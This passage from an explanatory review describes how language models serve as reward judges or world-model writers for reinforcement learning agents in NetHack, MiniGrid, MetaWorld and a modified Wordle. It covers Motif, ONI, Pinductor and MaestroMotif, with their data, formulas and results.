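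Language models have since become much better at predicting what happens next, at least when they know the rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the complete formal rules of 35 games, the current state and the players' moves. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state fully correctly in 96 percent of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 31 percent. The models did worse when they had to predict the result of several moves in a row.

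Training can also improve predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that it raised a model's accuracy in ALFWorld from 16.8 to 76.2 percent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that fine-tuned models predict almost perfectly in structured text games but much less accurately in WebShop, a more open-ended simulation of online shopping.

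The 0 percent in NetHack is therefore a poor guide to what current models can predict in simpler games. NetHack remains harder because much of the map is hidden and chance affects almost every fight. Better prediction may not improve play by much, since it made little difference in Che and colleagues' experiment.

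## How much the model must already know: model size, changed rules and unfamiliar tasks

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle and named the altered game Eldrow. They didn't tell Llama 3 about the change, and its preferences stopped matching the value function of a good Wordle player.

### One guess under two colour codes

In the standard code, green marks a letter in the right place, yellow marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and black marks a letter that isn't in the word. As an invented example, suppose a new code swaps green and black. The hidden word is CRANE, and two players have each made one guess:

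| Guess | Letters in the right place | Standard code | Swapped code | Swapped colours read by the standard code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 4 | green, green, green, black, green | black, black, black, green, black | Only the T is right |
| MOULD | 0 | five black | five green | The word is solved |

The judge correctly prefers CRATE under the standard code, but a judge that still assumes this code after the swap prefers MOULD. Nothing would lead it to answer "neither", because five green letters are the clearest sign of success under the code it assumes. Its reasoning may be sound apart from that false assumption, so asking it to think step by step probably wouldn't help.

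Training a reward model on many comparisons doesn't remove this kind of error either, because a judge that misreads the colours makes the same mistake every time. An agent trained on the judge's preferences would learn to guess words that share no letters with the hidden word. A person playing the game would notice the mistake at once, since five green letters wouldn't end the game, but the language model doesn't play and so gets no such feedback.

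To check how unfamiliar Eldrow's rules were to Llama, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues measured its perplexity on a written description of them. For a text of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. Llama's perplexity was 5.06 on the standard rules and 6.97 on Eldrow's. Because the difference was fairly small, the researchers tried the simplest remedy and put hints about the new rules in the prompt. The correlation with the value function then returned to the level they had seen in ordinary Wordle.

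Perplexity was a poor warning sign here, because it rose only modestly while the quality of the judgements collapsed. It measures how predictable a text is, and a rule can be worded predictably and still contradict the model's assumptions about the game.

Llama's success at ordinary Wordle didn't depend on memory alone either, because the usual prompt explains all three colours. A few correct sentences about the rules were apparently enough in both games. But whoever wrote those sentences for the changed game had to know that its rules were different.

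### Learning to describe a robot's task

Written hints may not be enough when the model judging the images interprets them poorly. In MetaWorld's sweep-into task, where a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole, agents trained on PaliGemma's judgements of images succeeded only 15 percent of the time. PaliGemma's perplexity on captions of these images was 16.03, which Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues took as another sign that it understood the scenes poorly. This perplexity can't be compared directly with the ones for Wordle, which came from a different model and different texts.

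The researchers then fine-tuned PaliGemma, which means they trained it further, to reproduce captions that GPT-4o had written for images of the robot. A few passes through about 100 image-caption pairs were enough to make agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeed much more often. The fine-tuning examples involved describing single images rather than choosing between two, so better descriptions seem to have led to better comparisons.

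The fine-tuning did little damage to PaliGemma's general abilities. Its results fell only slightly overall on four standard sets of questions about images, including POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there. Its results improved on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

Training PaliGemma to control the robot itself was much more damaging. The researchers replaced its least used tokens with codes for motor commands and trained it to imitate an expert. Whenever its control of the robot improved significantly, it lost its previous knowledge, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on captions is probably less disruptive because the model already produces ordinary language, while motor codes give some of its tokens a new meaning. Even so, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues note that training a model to act can be the better choice if only success at the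 task matters.

The captions also brought in outside knowledge, since GPT-4o could already describe the images. If no available model could describe a task, people would have to write the captions.

The benefit of extra information depends on the model that receives it. In another MetaWorld test, a language model wrote the reward as a program, using numerical measurements such as positions. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared two models with and without background knowledge about how the environment works:

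| Model writing the program | Success without background knowledge | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0% (± 1) | 10% (± 3) |
| GPT-4o | 5% (± 3) | 76% (± 6) |

GPT-4o couldn't write a useful reward without the information, and Llama could make little use of it. In Eldrow, however, Llama 3 needed only hints. Applying a corrected colour code to a guess is much easier than writing a program that rewards each stage of a robot's movement.

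### Does a larger model judge better?

Before building Motif's reward for NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues asked two language models about the game. FLAN-T5 XXL wrongly described NetHack as a first-person shooter. Llama 2 70B gave a full and mostly accurate account, including the Amulet, the random dungeons and the permanent death of the character. The researchers chose Llama 2 and did not train an agent on FLAN-T5's preferences, so we don't know how bad that reward would have been. A model that is wrong about the type of game could still rank killing a monster above bumping into a wall.

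A model that knows facts about the game can still misread its messages. "It's solid stone." appears when the character bumps into rock, but when Llama 2 judged this message, it explained that the character was standing on a stone floor.

Three experiments tested how much the judge's size or the information in its prompt matters for the agent. Klissarov and colleagues ran the first two, and Zheng and colleagues ran the third with Motif's original code and newer models:

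| Judge | Task | Hint about good play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters | Reach the third dungeon level | Yes | Larger models led to more success |
| Llama 2 with 70 billion | Score, with Motif's reward alone | With and without | Good scores without it, clearly better ones with it |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion | Score and Oracle | Yes | No significant difference |

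A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Motif's prompt usually includes a hint about monsters, gold and stairs. The "zero-knowledge" prompt leaves out this hint, but its name is slightly misleading because it still names the game as NetHack and includes an instruction for Llama to recall the game's goal before judging.

Differences between the experiments may explain why the first and third results seem to conflict. Llama 3.1 is a later generation, and its small version may already know what only the larger Llama 2 models knew. An agent can also raise its score in many ways, and it can solve the Oracle task by hallucinating, but to reach the third level it must find two staircases. A judge's mistakes may therefore matter more on the staircase task. Zheng and colleagues also used only 5 seeds, so they could have missed a modest difference.

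The hint probably reduced the difference as well. It lists three kinds of event that the judge should prefer, and many common messages mention them. Even the word matching that Zheng and colleagues tried came close to Motif in the early game, so an 8-billion-parameter model should have little trouble judging them. A fairer test of prior knowledge would compare small and large models using the zero-knowledge prompt, but neither paper reports one.

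The way Motif turns preferences into rewards can also hide differences between judges. Suppose there are only two messages, "The door opens." and "It's solid stone.", and they are equally common. One judge prefers the door in 95 percent of comparisons and another in 75 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two values is the logarithm of the odds:

- ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for the better judge
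- ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 for the weaker judge

Motif then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Both judges now give the door 1 and the stone −1, so the agents receive the same reward. A judge that prefers the door in only 5 percent of comparisons would reverse the two values, much as the misread colours reverse the ranking in the swapped version of Wordle.

With thousands of messages, a weak judge's random errors cancel less completely. They average out for a common message, which appears in many pairs, but a rare message may appear in only a few, so a single wrong answer can change its value considerably. A larger model should therefore help most with unusual messages, such as those about rare objects deep in the dungeon, where the agents in these experiments rarely went.

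### When the model must write down the rules

A language model needs more precise knowledge to state the rules of a game than to compare two messages. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, tested how this knowledge depends on the model and the information it receives. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a game whose full state the player can't see.

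Their method, Pinductor, has the language model write a world model, a program that predicts how the game behaves. Most of their tests use MiniGrid, a set of small rooms in which the agent sees only a 3 × 3 area. In these rooms, the method works as follows:

1. The language model receives 10 recorded games, a short description of the task and a code template that lists the objects and actions. The recordings show observations, actions and rewards, but never the full state.
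2. It writes four functions, which describe the starting state, the effects of actions, what the agent sees and what earns a reward.
3. A scoring program runs the recorded actions through the new world model, starting from several possible states, and compares the predicted observations with the real ones.
4. The language model receives the score and the worst mismatches, then revises its program.
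5. A planner uses the program to choose actions in the real game. After each of three games, the language model may revise the program again.

The comparison in step 3 gives each possible state a weight of exp(−d/κ), where d measures the mismatch and κ is 0.2. If the predicted view gets one of the eight cells around the agent wrong, d is about 0.40 and the weight falls from 1 to about 0.13. The score is the average logarithm of these weights, added up over each recorded game, so the program scores well only if its predictions keep matching what the agent saw.

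Unlike Motif's judge, this language model supplies the rules as well as the reward, and it learns from the agent's games. It shows what prior knowledge can contribute, but because of those games it is not an example of learning "without interaction".

Six and colleagues tried three language models on two of the rooms. In Lava, the agent must find the only gap in a wall of lava. In Unlock, it must fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. The rewards are averages over 10 seeds, with the share of games won in brackets:

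| Language model | Lava | Unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.07 (10%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.59 (83%) | 0.36 (53%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 (87%) | 0.37 (50%) |

Six and colleagues interpret this as a threshold: a model either can or can't write a usable program, and further ability adds little. Three models are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and they differ in more than size. The plateau probably also has different causes in the two rooms. In Lava, a correct program written by people earned 0.56 with the same planner, so the stronger models had little left to gain. In Unlock, the correct program earned 0.75, about twice as much as either stronger model, yet replacing Qwen3.6 Plus with Claude Opus 4.7 brought no improvement.

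### Taking away the description

Six and colleagues also varied the description, using Qwen3.6 Plus. For Lava, the shortest version was "10x10 grid with lava." The full version explained that the wall had exactly one gap, gave the positions of the agent and the goal, and added that the wall and gap moved between games. These are the average rewards with no description and with the full one:

| Room | No description | Full description |
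|---|---|---|
| Corners: find the goal in one of four corners | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Four rooms: find the goal in another room | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Lava | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Unlock | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The first column's values are rough because they come from only 9 games per room, compared with 30 for the second. Without a description, the reward averaged 0.19 over the four rooms. A simple method that had access to the full state and counted what happened in 1,000 recorded games averaged 0.20. Even without a description, the language model therefore made up for much of the missing data, although it still had the code template, which included names such as "lava" and "goal".

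These names also helped Pinductor, whose results fell in every room when Six and colleagues replaced them with uninformative labels. Results fell less for POMDP Coder, an earlier method that learns from the full state of each game. The extra data may have partly replaced the knowledge the names provided.

In a separate test, the language model received only actions and observations, without a description or rewards. It worked out the key and the locked door in most runs, because the recordings showed the door changing after the agent used it. It never recognised lava as dangerous, because that danger shows up in the reward and in the end of the game, and the researchers had withheld both.

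The model's prior knowledge was rarely enough to produce a good program on the first attempt. With a single proposal and no revisions, Pinductor won 8 percent of games in Lava and 5 percent in Four rooms, compared with 83 and 80 percent for the full method.

### Which wrong assumptions matter

Because each world model is a program, Six and colleagues could compare it with the real game in every possible situation. In Lava, 5 of the 10 final programs wrongly prevented the agent from stepping into lava. In the real game, the agent can do so, and the game then ends without a reward. Yet these programs earned 0.46 on average, compared with 0.51 for the correct ones.

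The mistake did little harm because it didn't change which action was best. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and a correct step now is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. In the real game, stepping into lava is worth 0. In the mistaken program, the agent stays where it is and loses a turn, so stepping into lava is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53. Both values are below 0.59, so the planner chooses the correct step either way.

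A similar mistake was disastrous in Block, a game that the researchers built. A gripper moves along three columns and must stack six numbered blocks in order. Only the column it is at and the block it holds are visible. If it tries to move past the end of the row, it stays in place, but in some of the programs it reappeared at the other end. The planner therefore calculated that it could cross the row in one move instead of two, and kept trying to do so. Games played with a correct program earned 0.257 on average, almost the same as with the true rules, while those played with the mistaken program earned exactly 0.

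The recorded games don't show what happens when the gripper pushes against the end of the row, because it never did so in their 780 steps. After studying them, the language model still guessed the right rule in 8 of 10 runs, perhaps because it rates a blocked move as more likely.

The two runs that began with the wrong rule kept it through all three games, even though playing should have exposed the mistake, since the gripper did not move each time it tried the shortcut. Three other runs began with the right rule but replaced it with the wrong one while revising their programs, and only one of them changed it back.

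## Where the judged observations come from: fixed data against live annotation

Motif's language model never played NetHack. The messages it judged came from agents that had learned the game from its score. Klissarov and colleagues trained ten agents for 1 billion steps each and recorded 100 games from each agent every 100 million steps, which produced about 10,000 games by players ranging from near-beginners to fairly experienced ones. They kept only the observations, not the actions or rewards, so videos of people playing might have worked just as well. They didn't need the players to be good, but they assumed that the recordings covered enough of the game.

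The in-game score is a fairly dense reward, so Motif's results on the sparse tasks are less independent of dense rewards than they look. Motif's agents reached the fourth dungeon level with the help of a reward model built from the games of agents that had learned from an easier reward. Zheng and colleagues object that designers usually want an intrinsic reward because they have no reward an agent can learn from, yet collecting varied data for Motif tends to require such a reward. They estimate that collecting the data takes an extra 1 billion steps of play. There were ten runs, so the total was closer to 10 billion, although the same recordings were then used for every task.

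### Cutting Motif's data down

Klissarov and colleagues tested how much the quality of these recordings matters by removing some of the 500,000 pairs. In one test, they discarded every pair with a message from a game that scored above a limit, using limits of 1,300, 1,000, 700 and 400. In the other, they reduced variety by discarding pairs with a message from the highest- or lowest-scoring games. They then trained new reward models, and new agents with both intrinsic and extrinsic reward.

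The agents' performance hardly fell until the limit dropped below 700 or the cut exceeded 25 percent at each end. At those points about 100,000 pairs remained. With a limit of 400 or a cut of 35 percent, only a few tens of thousands remained, and performance collapsed.

Poor players can therefore supply useful messages, since even an agent that dies early has usually opened doors, bumped into walls and fought a newt. With the full data, Motif's agents sometimes scored twice as much as the agents that had collected it, so the reward model didn't limit them to the earlier agents' level of play.

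The cause of the collapse is less clear, because both tests reduced the number of pairs along with their quality. A pair survives only if both of its messages do. If a cut leaves a share p of the messages, it leaves about p² of the randomly drawn pairs:

| Cut at each end | Messages left | Pairs left (calculated) | Agent's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 405,000 | Little or no loss |
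| 15% | 70% | 245,000 | Little or no loss |
| 25% | 50% | 125,000 | Little or no loss |
| 35% | 30% | 45,000 | Collapse |

The last row could mean that the messages had become too uniform, or that 45,000 comparisons are too few to train the reward model. Training on 45,000 pairs drawn at random from the full data would distinguish between the two explanations.

Even the low-scoring games came from agents being trained on the score, so these tests can't show whether Motif would work if no such reward existed.

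### Labelling messages while the agent plays

Zheng and colleagues' system ONI, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025, removed the need for recordings. The agent starts with no skill and no data. A language model running alongside the training judges the messages the agent encounters, and its answers become the agent's intrinsic reward within the same run. Two of the five researchers, Mikael Henaff and Amy Zhang, had also worked on Motif.

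The difficulty is speed. ONI runs 480 copies of the game at once, and without a language model the training program gets through about 32,000 steps per second. A language model can't keep up with that, and waiting for it would slow the training enormously. Zheng and colleagues let the two run independently:

1. The agent plays, and the training program checks whether it already has a label for each message.
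2. If it doesn't, it puts the message at the top of a waiting list.
3. On a separate machine, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters takes the newest messages from the list and labels them.
4. The training program stores each label and uses it from then on. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing with whatever labels exist.

The language model annotates the newest messages first, so its annotations keep up with what the agent is encountering. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for its simplicity and suggest that picking the messages the reward model is least certain about might be better.

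The system kept 80 to 95 percent of its original speed. It ran at about 30,000 steps per second when it only stored labels and 26,000 when it also trained a reward model. A run of 2 billion steps took 19 to 20 hours. In that time, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages on one A100 GPU, or 0.04 percent of the observations. On an older V100, the share was often no more than 0.02 percent.

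These shares make the coverage look worse than it is. Most NetHack screens show no message, and the common messages recur often. ONI queries the language model about each message only once and reuses the label whenever the message reappears. At a steady rate, the model would label about 7,000 messages in the first ten minutes, when the agent has completed less than 1 percent of its training. Most of the messages a beginner sees regularly could have a label by then.

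ONI needs about 20 GPU hours of labelling per run, compared with roughly 360 for Motif's full set of comparisons. Much of this difference comes from ONI's smaller language model. Motif's comparisons can be reused for any number of runs, while ONI starts labelling again each time, so the two would have used similar amounts of GPU time after about 18 runs.

### Three rewards from the same source

Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the language model's answers into a reward. In the first two, the language model labels one message at a time as helpful or unhelpful.

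The simplest version is a lookup table, H. If H(m) is the stored label of message m, 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, then

r_int(m) = H(m) if m is in the table, and 0 otherwise

This version doesn't train a reward model, but it can't reward a message that the language model hasn't labelled yet. The agent earns nothing at first for killing an unfamiliar monster, even if the table has labels for fifty similar messages.

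The classifier solves that problem with a small network that learns to predict the labels. It outputs P(m), the estimated probability that message m is helpful, and

r_int(m) = 1 if P(m) > η, and 0 otherwise

with the threshold η (eta) set to 0.5. To keep the network from fitting the first few labels too closely, Zheng and colleagues updated it only a few times for each new batch of labels until they had 25,000, and continuously after that.

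The third version is a ranking model. The language model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns its choices into values r(m). The reward is

r_int(m) = z(m) if z(m) > ν, and 0 otherwise, where z(m) = (r(m) − μ) / σ

Motif could calculate the average μ and the standard deviation σ once, because its data never changed. ONI has to update both as the agent plays. It also has no fixed set of values from which to take the threshold ν, so it uses the average of the standard normal distribution, 0.

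As a side effect of the moving average, the reward for a message can change while its value stays the same. Suppose the value of "The door opens." is 1 throughout training. Early on, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the message earns a reward of 1. Later, as the agent sees more good messages, the average rises to 0.8 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5. The same message now earns (1 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.4.

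All three rewards also use Motif's count term, and the agent learns from r_ext + β r_int, where β weights the intrinsic reward. For the lookup table and the classifier, a larger β worked better on the sparse tasks and a smaller one on the score task, where the game's own reward is informative. The ranking model was less sensitive to β.

ONI's labeling prompt also gave more guidance than Motif's. It repeated the hint about monsters, gold and stairs, and added four worked examples. The examples labeled killing a goblin and gaining a level, hearing someone count money, and picking up five gold pieces as helpful, and "That door is closed." as not helpful. The language model was to use the helpful label only for extremely helpful messages. So although ONI's agents needed no recordings or score, they did benefit from a person's idea of good play.

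### Results without recorded games

Zheng and colleagues compared ONI with Motif on four tasks, using 5 seeds and 2 billion steps. ONI's classifier matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels. It did worse only on the Oracle task, where it still performed well. An agent with only the game's reward failed completely on the three sparse-reward tasks.

The Oracle result is hard to interpret because an agent can solve this task by making its character hallucinate. Zheng and colleagues knew this and kept the task as a test of learning from a sparse reward. A higher success rate may therefore mean that more agents learned to hallucinate.

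The three versions of ONI differed less than their designs suggest:

| Version | Can it reward a new message? | Can it tell good from very good? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | Often close to the classifier |
| Classifier | Yes | No | A modest but consistent improvement on the table |
| Ranking model | Yes | Yes | No significant gain over the classifier |

The lookup table probably did well because helpful messages such as "You find a hidden passage." recur often in the early game. In a game with more varied captions, most would be new and the table would be nearly useless. Zheng and colleagues expect the classifier's lead to grow in such games.

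They also trained agents on the intrinsic reward alone and measured experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored. All versions of ONI made meaningful progress on every measure, and the classifier beat Motif on three of the four. Zheng and colleagues point out that Motif isn't really comparable, because its recordings depended on the score. These results are the strongest evidence that the score was convenient for Motif but not necessary. An agent can start from random play, collect its own messages and learn roughly as well, at least in the early game.

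### How many labels the agent needs

Zheng and colleagues roughly doubled the number of labels by giving the language model four V100s instead of one, but performance on the score and Oracle tasks did not change significantly. Many of the extra labels were probably redundant, such as a label for picking up 37 gold pieces when the table already has one for 36.

They then randomly discarded labels on the Oracle task, keeping 10 percent or 1 percent. With 1 percent, the lookup table's performance dropped sharply, while the classifier did about as well as before. A full run produces at most about 810,000 labels, so the classifier was learning from roughly 8,000 or fewer. Motif's performance collapsed with a few tens of thousands of comparisons. The tasks, language models and types of judgement differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that labelling single messages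 as helpful or unhelpful is an efficient way to use a language model when the agent only needs to learn about common events.

The choice of messages can matter more than their number. For the ranking model, Zheng and colleagues tried removing duplicates before drawing pairs, so that the language model wouldn't judge the same messages repeatedly. The list levelled off at about 70,000 different messages, and the agent failed to learn. They think the cause was the blank message, which the agent sees more than any other. Once duplicates are removed, each message is equally likely to be drawn, so the blank message appears in only about one pair in 35,000. It appears far more often if duplicates are kept, and the ranking model can then place it reliably. An error in its value affects most of the game, far more than an error in the value of a rare message would.

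Because the language model was asked only once about each message, the classifier never saw the same message with two different labels, and its outputs drifted towards 0 or 1 as training went on. Using the probability itself as the reward, or changing the threshold, therefore made little difference. A wrong label also stays in ONI's lookup table until the end of the run, whereas Motif's many comparisons can average out an occasional wrong answer.

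### Gold without killing, killing without gold

Zheng and colleagues also wanted to compare ONI with ELLM, but the original method is too slow for billions of steps. Even converting each message into a vector with SentenceBERT reduced the speed on a V100 from 28,000 to 1,400 steps per second, and that was with stored vectors for messages that had appeared before. They therefore used their word-matching reward instead. For a message m and a written goal g, it is

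r_int(m) = cos(E(m), E(g)) / N(m)³

where E is the sum of the word vectors, cos is the cosine similarity and N(m) is Motif's count.

This reward failed to separate two opposite goals, which Zheng and colleagues summarise as "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". The two phrases contain the same seven words. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so E(g) is the same for both, and every message earns the same reward for either phrase. The actual goals were longer and came from the instructions for Motif's Gold Collector and Monster Slayer, so their vectors differed slightly, but not enough to make the two agents behave differently.

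ONI's lookup table did produce two different agents, but Zheng and colleagues had rewritten the worked examples for each goal, which gave the language model behind the table help that the word vectors didn't have. In these examples, picking up five gold pieces was unhelpful under the combat goal, and killing a goblin was unhelpful under the gold goal. Part of the difference may come from the examples rather than from the language model's understanding of "do not". But adding up word vectors can't represent which verb a "not" applies to, however clearly the goal is worded.

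### Replacing the count with a prompt

Both Motif and ONI judge single messages and rely on the count to stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Counting works in NetHack because the game produces short, exact messages, but it would be much harder with camera images, which are almost never identical. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues therefore tried using the language model instead of the count to discourage repetition in NetHack.

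They changed the comparisons so that the language model read two sequences of observations instead of two single ones, and they told it in the prompt to avoid sequences with a lot of repetition. With these changes, agents did about as well in score, area explored and dungeon level as agents with the count.

This worked only when the reward model also read a sequence and the language model kept judging new sequences while the agent was learning. If either condition was missing, performance collapsed.

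The reward model has to read a sequence because a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current observation, cannot always match the judge's preferences. Suppose such a reward gives values h, d and n to the messages about finding a helmet, opening a door and killing a newt. An agent that does all three earns h + d + n, while an agent that repeats one of them three times earns 3h, 3d or 3n. The judge prefers the varied sequence to all three repetitive ones. But three times the largest value is always at least h + d + n, so at least one repetitive sequence earns as much as the varied one or more, regardless of the training data.

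Motif's reward already avoided this problem, because the count depends on what happened earlier in the episode. The researchers wrote that dependence by hand, but the new method learns it from the language model's preferences.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues separately tested whether a language model can recognise novelty from an agent's history. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 500-frame video of an agent exploring the bottom-left room of a maze, along with single frames from a different episode, and asked which frames showed somewhere new. It correctly picked the frames from the top-right room. They suggest using such answers as an intrinsic reward but did not train an agent on them.

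### Why fixed judgements go stale

A reward model is most reliable in situations like those in its training data, but the agent reaches other situations as it learns. Training also tends to push the agent toward whatever the reward model overrates, so an error that hardly mattered in the old data can become the agent's main source of reward.

Suppose that a fixed reward model overrates one message by 0.5 and every other message by 0.01. The earlier agents saw the overrated message 1 percent of the time, so the average error in their data was about 0.015. The new agent learns that this message earns a high reward and acts so as to see it 40 percent of the time. The average error rises to about 0.21, fourteen times as large, even though the reward model has not changed.

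Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues express the same idea in their version of the theory of heuristics. The agent's shortfall, compared with the best policy, has three terms:

shortfall = c₁ G_old + c₂ G_new + c₃ B_new

c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants that are not negative. G_old and G_new measure how far the agent is from solving the altered task, in the states of the original data and in the states it visits now. B_new is the average amount by which the heuristic, the guess at future reward, exceeds the best achievable value in the altered task. This average also runs over the states the agent visits now, so a heuristic that was accurate on the original data can still have a large error. This is what they mean by a heuristic becoming "stale".

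*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* had reported a similar failure in tests where a program that knew the true reward stood in for the human judges. When this program compared clips only from the beginning of training, the reward model learned just part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This is probably because an untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the early clips show very little scoring.

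Motif's judgements never changed, yet its agents kept improving for billions of steps, and ONI's fresh labels did not produce clearly better agents than Motif's old ones. These results concern single messages, so they do not necessarily contradict the collapse that Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues saw with fixed preferences over sequences. A beginner and a better player both see "The door opens.", and recordings from agents at several stages of training cover most of what happens in the early game. Sequences vary far more, because 1,000 common messages allow 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five, and a new policy will mostly produce sequences that no earlier agent did. A judge of sequences therefore needs fresh examples much sooner. Motif's fixed data would probably become a problem too if agents reached the deeper levels of NetHack, where the messages themselves are new.

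Fresh labels also correct only some mistakes. A label from the language model can correct the reward model's error on a message that wasn't in its training data, but if the language model itself is wrong, querying it again gives the same wrong answer. ONI's prompt doesn't describe what the agent can do, so the language model could label a helmet as helpful to an agent that cannot wear one.

The value of a message can also change as the agent improves. Going downstairs is dangerous for a weak character but useful for a strong one. ONI updates its set of labeled messages but labels each message only once, so "You descend the stairs." keeps the same label throughout training.

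### What remains of "without interaction"

ONI's language model still doesn't choose actions, and its weights don't change. It isn't given the game's reward or told whether the agent survived, and its judgment of a message doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. In this sense it judges without interaction, as Motif's does. The agent's play affects only which messages the model is given.

ONI removes the need for earlier agents that learned from the score, but its labels depend on the agent's own play. If the agent never gets past the first few levels, the language model never receives messages from deeper ones, and any knowledge it has of those levels goes unused.

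When a language model judges sequences of messages, it can take account of some consequences of the agent's behaviour. If the agent keeps returning to the same helmet, a language model judging one message at a time would identify a useful object each time. Given the sequence, it can detect that the agent is getting nowhere and discourage the loop, even without information that the agent lacks a command for wearing helmets. The language model does not learn from this and would make the same initial mistake with the next agent, but the reward model trained on its new judgements does change in response to the agent's behaviour.

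## Rewards for separate skills in NetHack

Motif and ONI each give the agent one reward for everything it does in NetHack. A single reward is hard to design when the agent needs to behave in opposite ways at different times. The Gnomish Mines, the dungeon's first side branch, begin at a second staircase on one of levels 2 to 4. An agent that always takes the first staircase it finds can miss the Mines and then has to climb back up to reach them. Delphi, the Oracle's level, is in the main branch, so an agent in the Mines has to climb out to get there.

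*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* compares agents trained for 40 billion steps. An ordinary agent, rewarded for revealing new parts of the map, entered the Mines in fewer than half of its games. An agent that also got a fixed reward for going up entered the Mines much more often but still rarely reached Delphi. Only an agent that could change the weights of five rewards during the game often reached both.

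The researchers wrote those five rewards by hand. *MaestroMotif*, by Klissarov, Henaff and others, had already described a way to get a separate reward for each behaviour from a language model. It was released in December 2024 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### Five descriptions and five rewards

A skill in MaestroMotif is a policy for one kind of behaviour, with rules for when it may start and when it stops. The researchers chose five skills and described each in a sentence or two:

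| Skill | Llama should prefer | Llama should reject or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Fighting monsters and finding gold or scrolls on the current level | Changing level |
| Descender | Going down urgently | Staying on the level or going up |
| Ascender | Going up | Staying on the level, whatever the consequences |
| Merchant | Negotiating with shopkeepers and selling to them | Stealing from shops |
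| Worshipper | Using altars to find out whether items are cursed or blessed | Praying for its own sake |

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters then compared pairs of captions once for each skill, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of answers, as in Motif. In every prompt, they also instructed Llama to reject anything that angers the character's god.

The reward goes only to the top 15 percent of values, or the top 5 percent for the Discoverer, whereas Motif rewarded the top half. The researchers also shortened the count that reduces the reward for repetition from the whole episode to the last 20 steps, because counting over a whole episode is difficult in many other environments. With the shorter count, a skill can also receive its full reward again later in the same game, which suits an Ascender that has to climb several staircases.

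### What the messages left out

In Motif, the language model judged play from the game's messages alone. In early experiments, the researchers found that these did not give Llama enough context to judge separate skills. For example, "You kill the newt!" is the same message on the first level and the fourth. The level hardly matters for judging whether the agent is playing well, since killing a monster is usually better than bumping into a wall. But the Ascender's reward depends on whether the character has just climbed, and most messages don't show that.

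The researchers therefore added the character's dungeon level and experience level to the captions, along with how much each had changed over the previous 100 steps. Suppose two characters are both on dungeon level 3 with a blank message line, but a hundred steps ago one was on level 2 and the other was on level 4. Their messages and current levels are identical, so a judge needs the change to choose between them. It can then prefer the first character for the Descender and the second for the Ascender.

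According to *MaestroMotif*, performance fell to almost 30 percent of its normal level without these statistics. It fell by a similar amount when Llama received the current statistics but not the changes. The researchers use hunger to explain the second result. A "hungry" character may have been full earlier, or may have been close to fainting and then eaten, and a judge should treat these cases differently.

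These results suggest another reason why Motif's agent went down only slightly more often when the prompt called for it. Going deeper is hard, but the captions probably also contained too little information about depth for Llama to reward it. Messages were enough for Llama to reward generally sensible play, but not movement in a particular direction. However, the researchers measured success on the final tasks rather than the accuracy of Llama's answers, so it is unclear which skills suffered most.

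Another addition was recordings of human games, which cover situations that the agents rarely reached. Leaving these out also lowered performance.

### Code for starting, stopping and taking turns

A reward defines a skill's goal, but the agent also has to choose which skill to use. Before training began, a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, wrote Python code to make that choice.

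Only the Merchant and Worshipper skills have conditions for starting. The code for these conditions checks for a shopkeeper or an altar using the symbols and colours on the map around the character, and it can also use the number of items the agent carries. The code for stopping a skill uses how long the skill has been running and whether the level has changed. The researchers told Llama that a shop or an altar should interrupt whatever skill is running.

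Llama also wrote the program that chooses skills during training. The researchers asked for a strategy that explores each of the first few levels fully, going all the way down and then back up, with interruptions for shops and altars. To check its work, Llama wrote a small simulation of the game, ran the program in it and judged whether the resulting sequence of skills matched the instructions. If it didn't match, Llama could revise the program up to three times.

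This check can find faulty logic but not a false assumption about NetHack, because Llama also wrote the simulation. In the simulation shown in *MaestroMotif*, the Descender goes down one level every time the program selects it, but in the real game it may fail to find the stairs or die on the way.

### Why the skills had to train together

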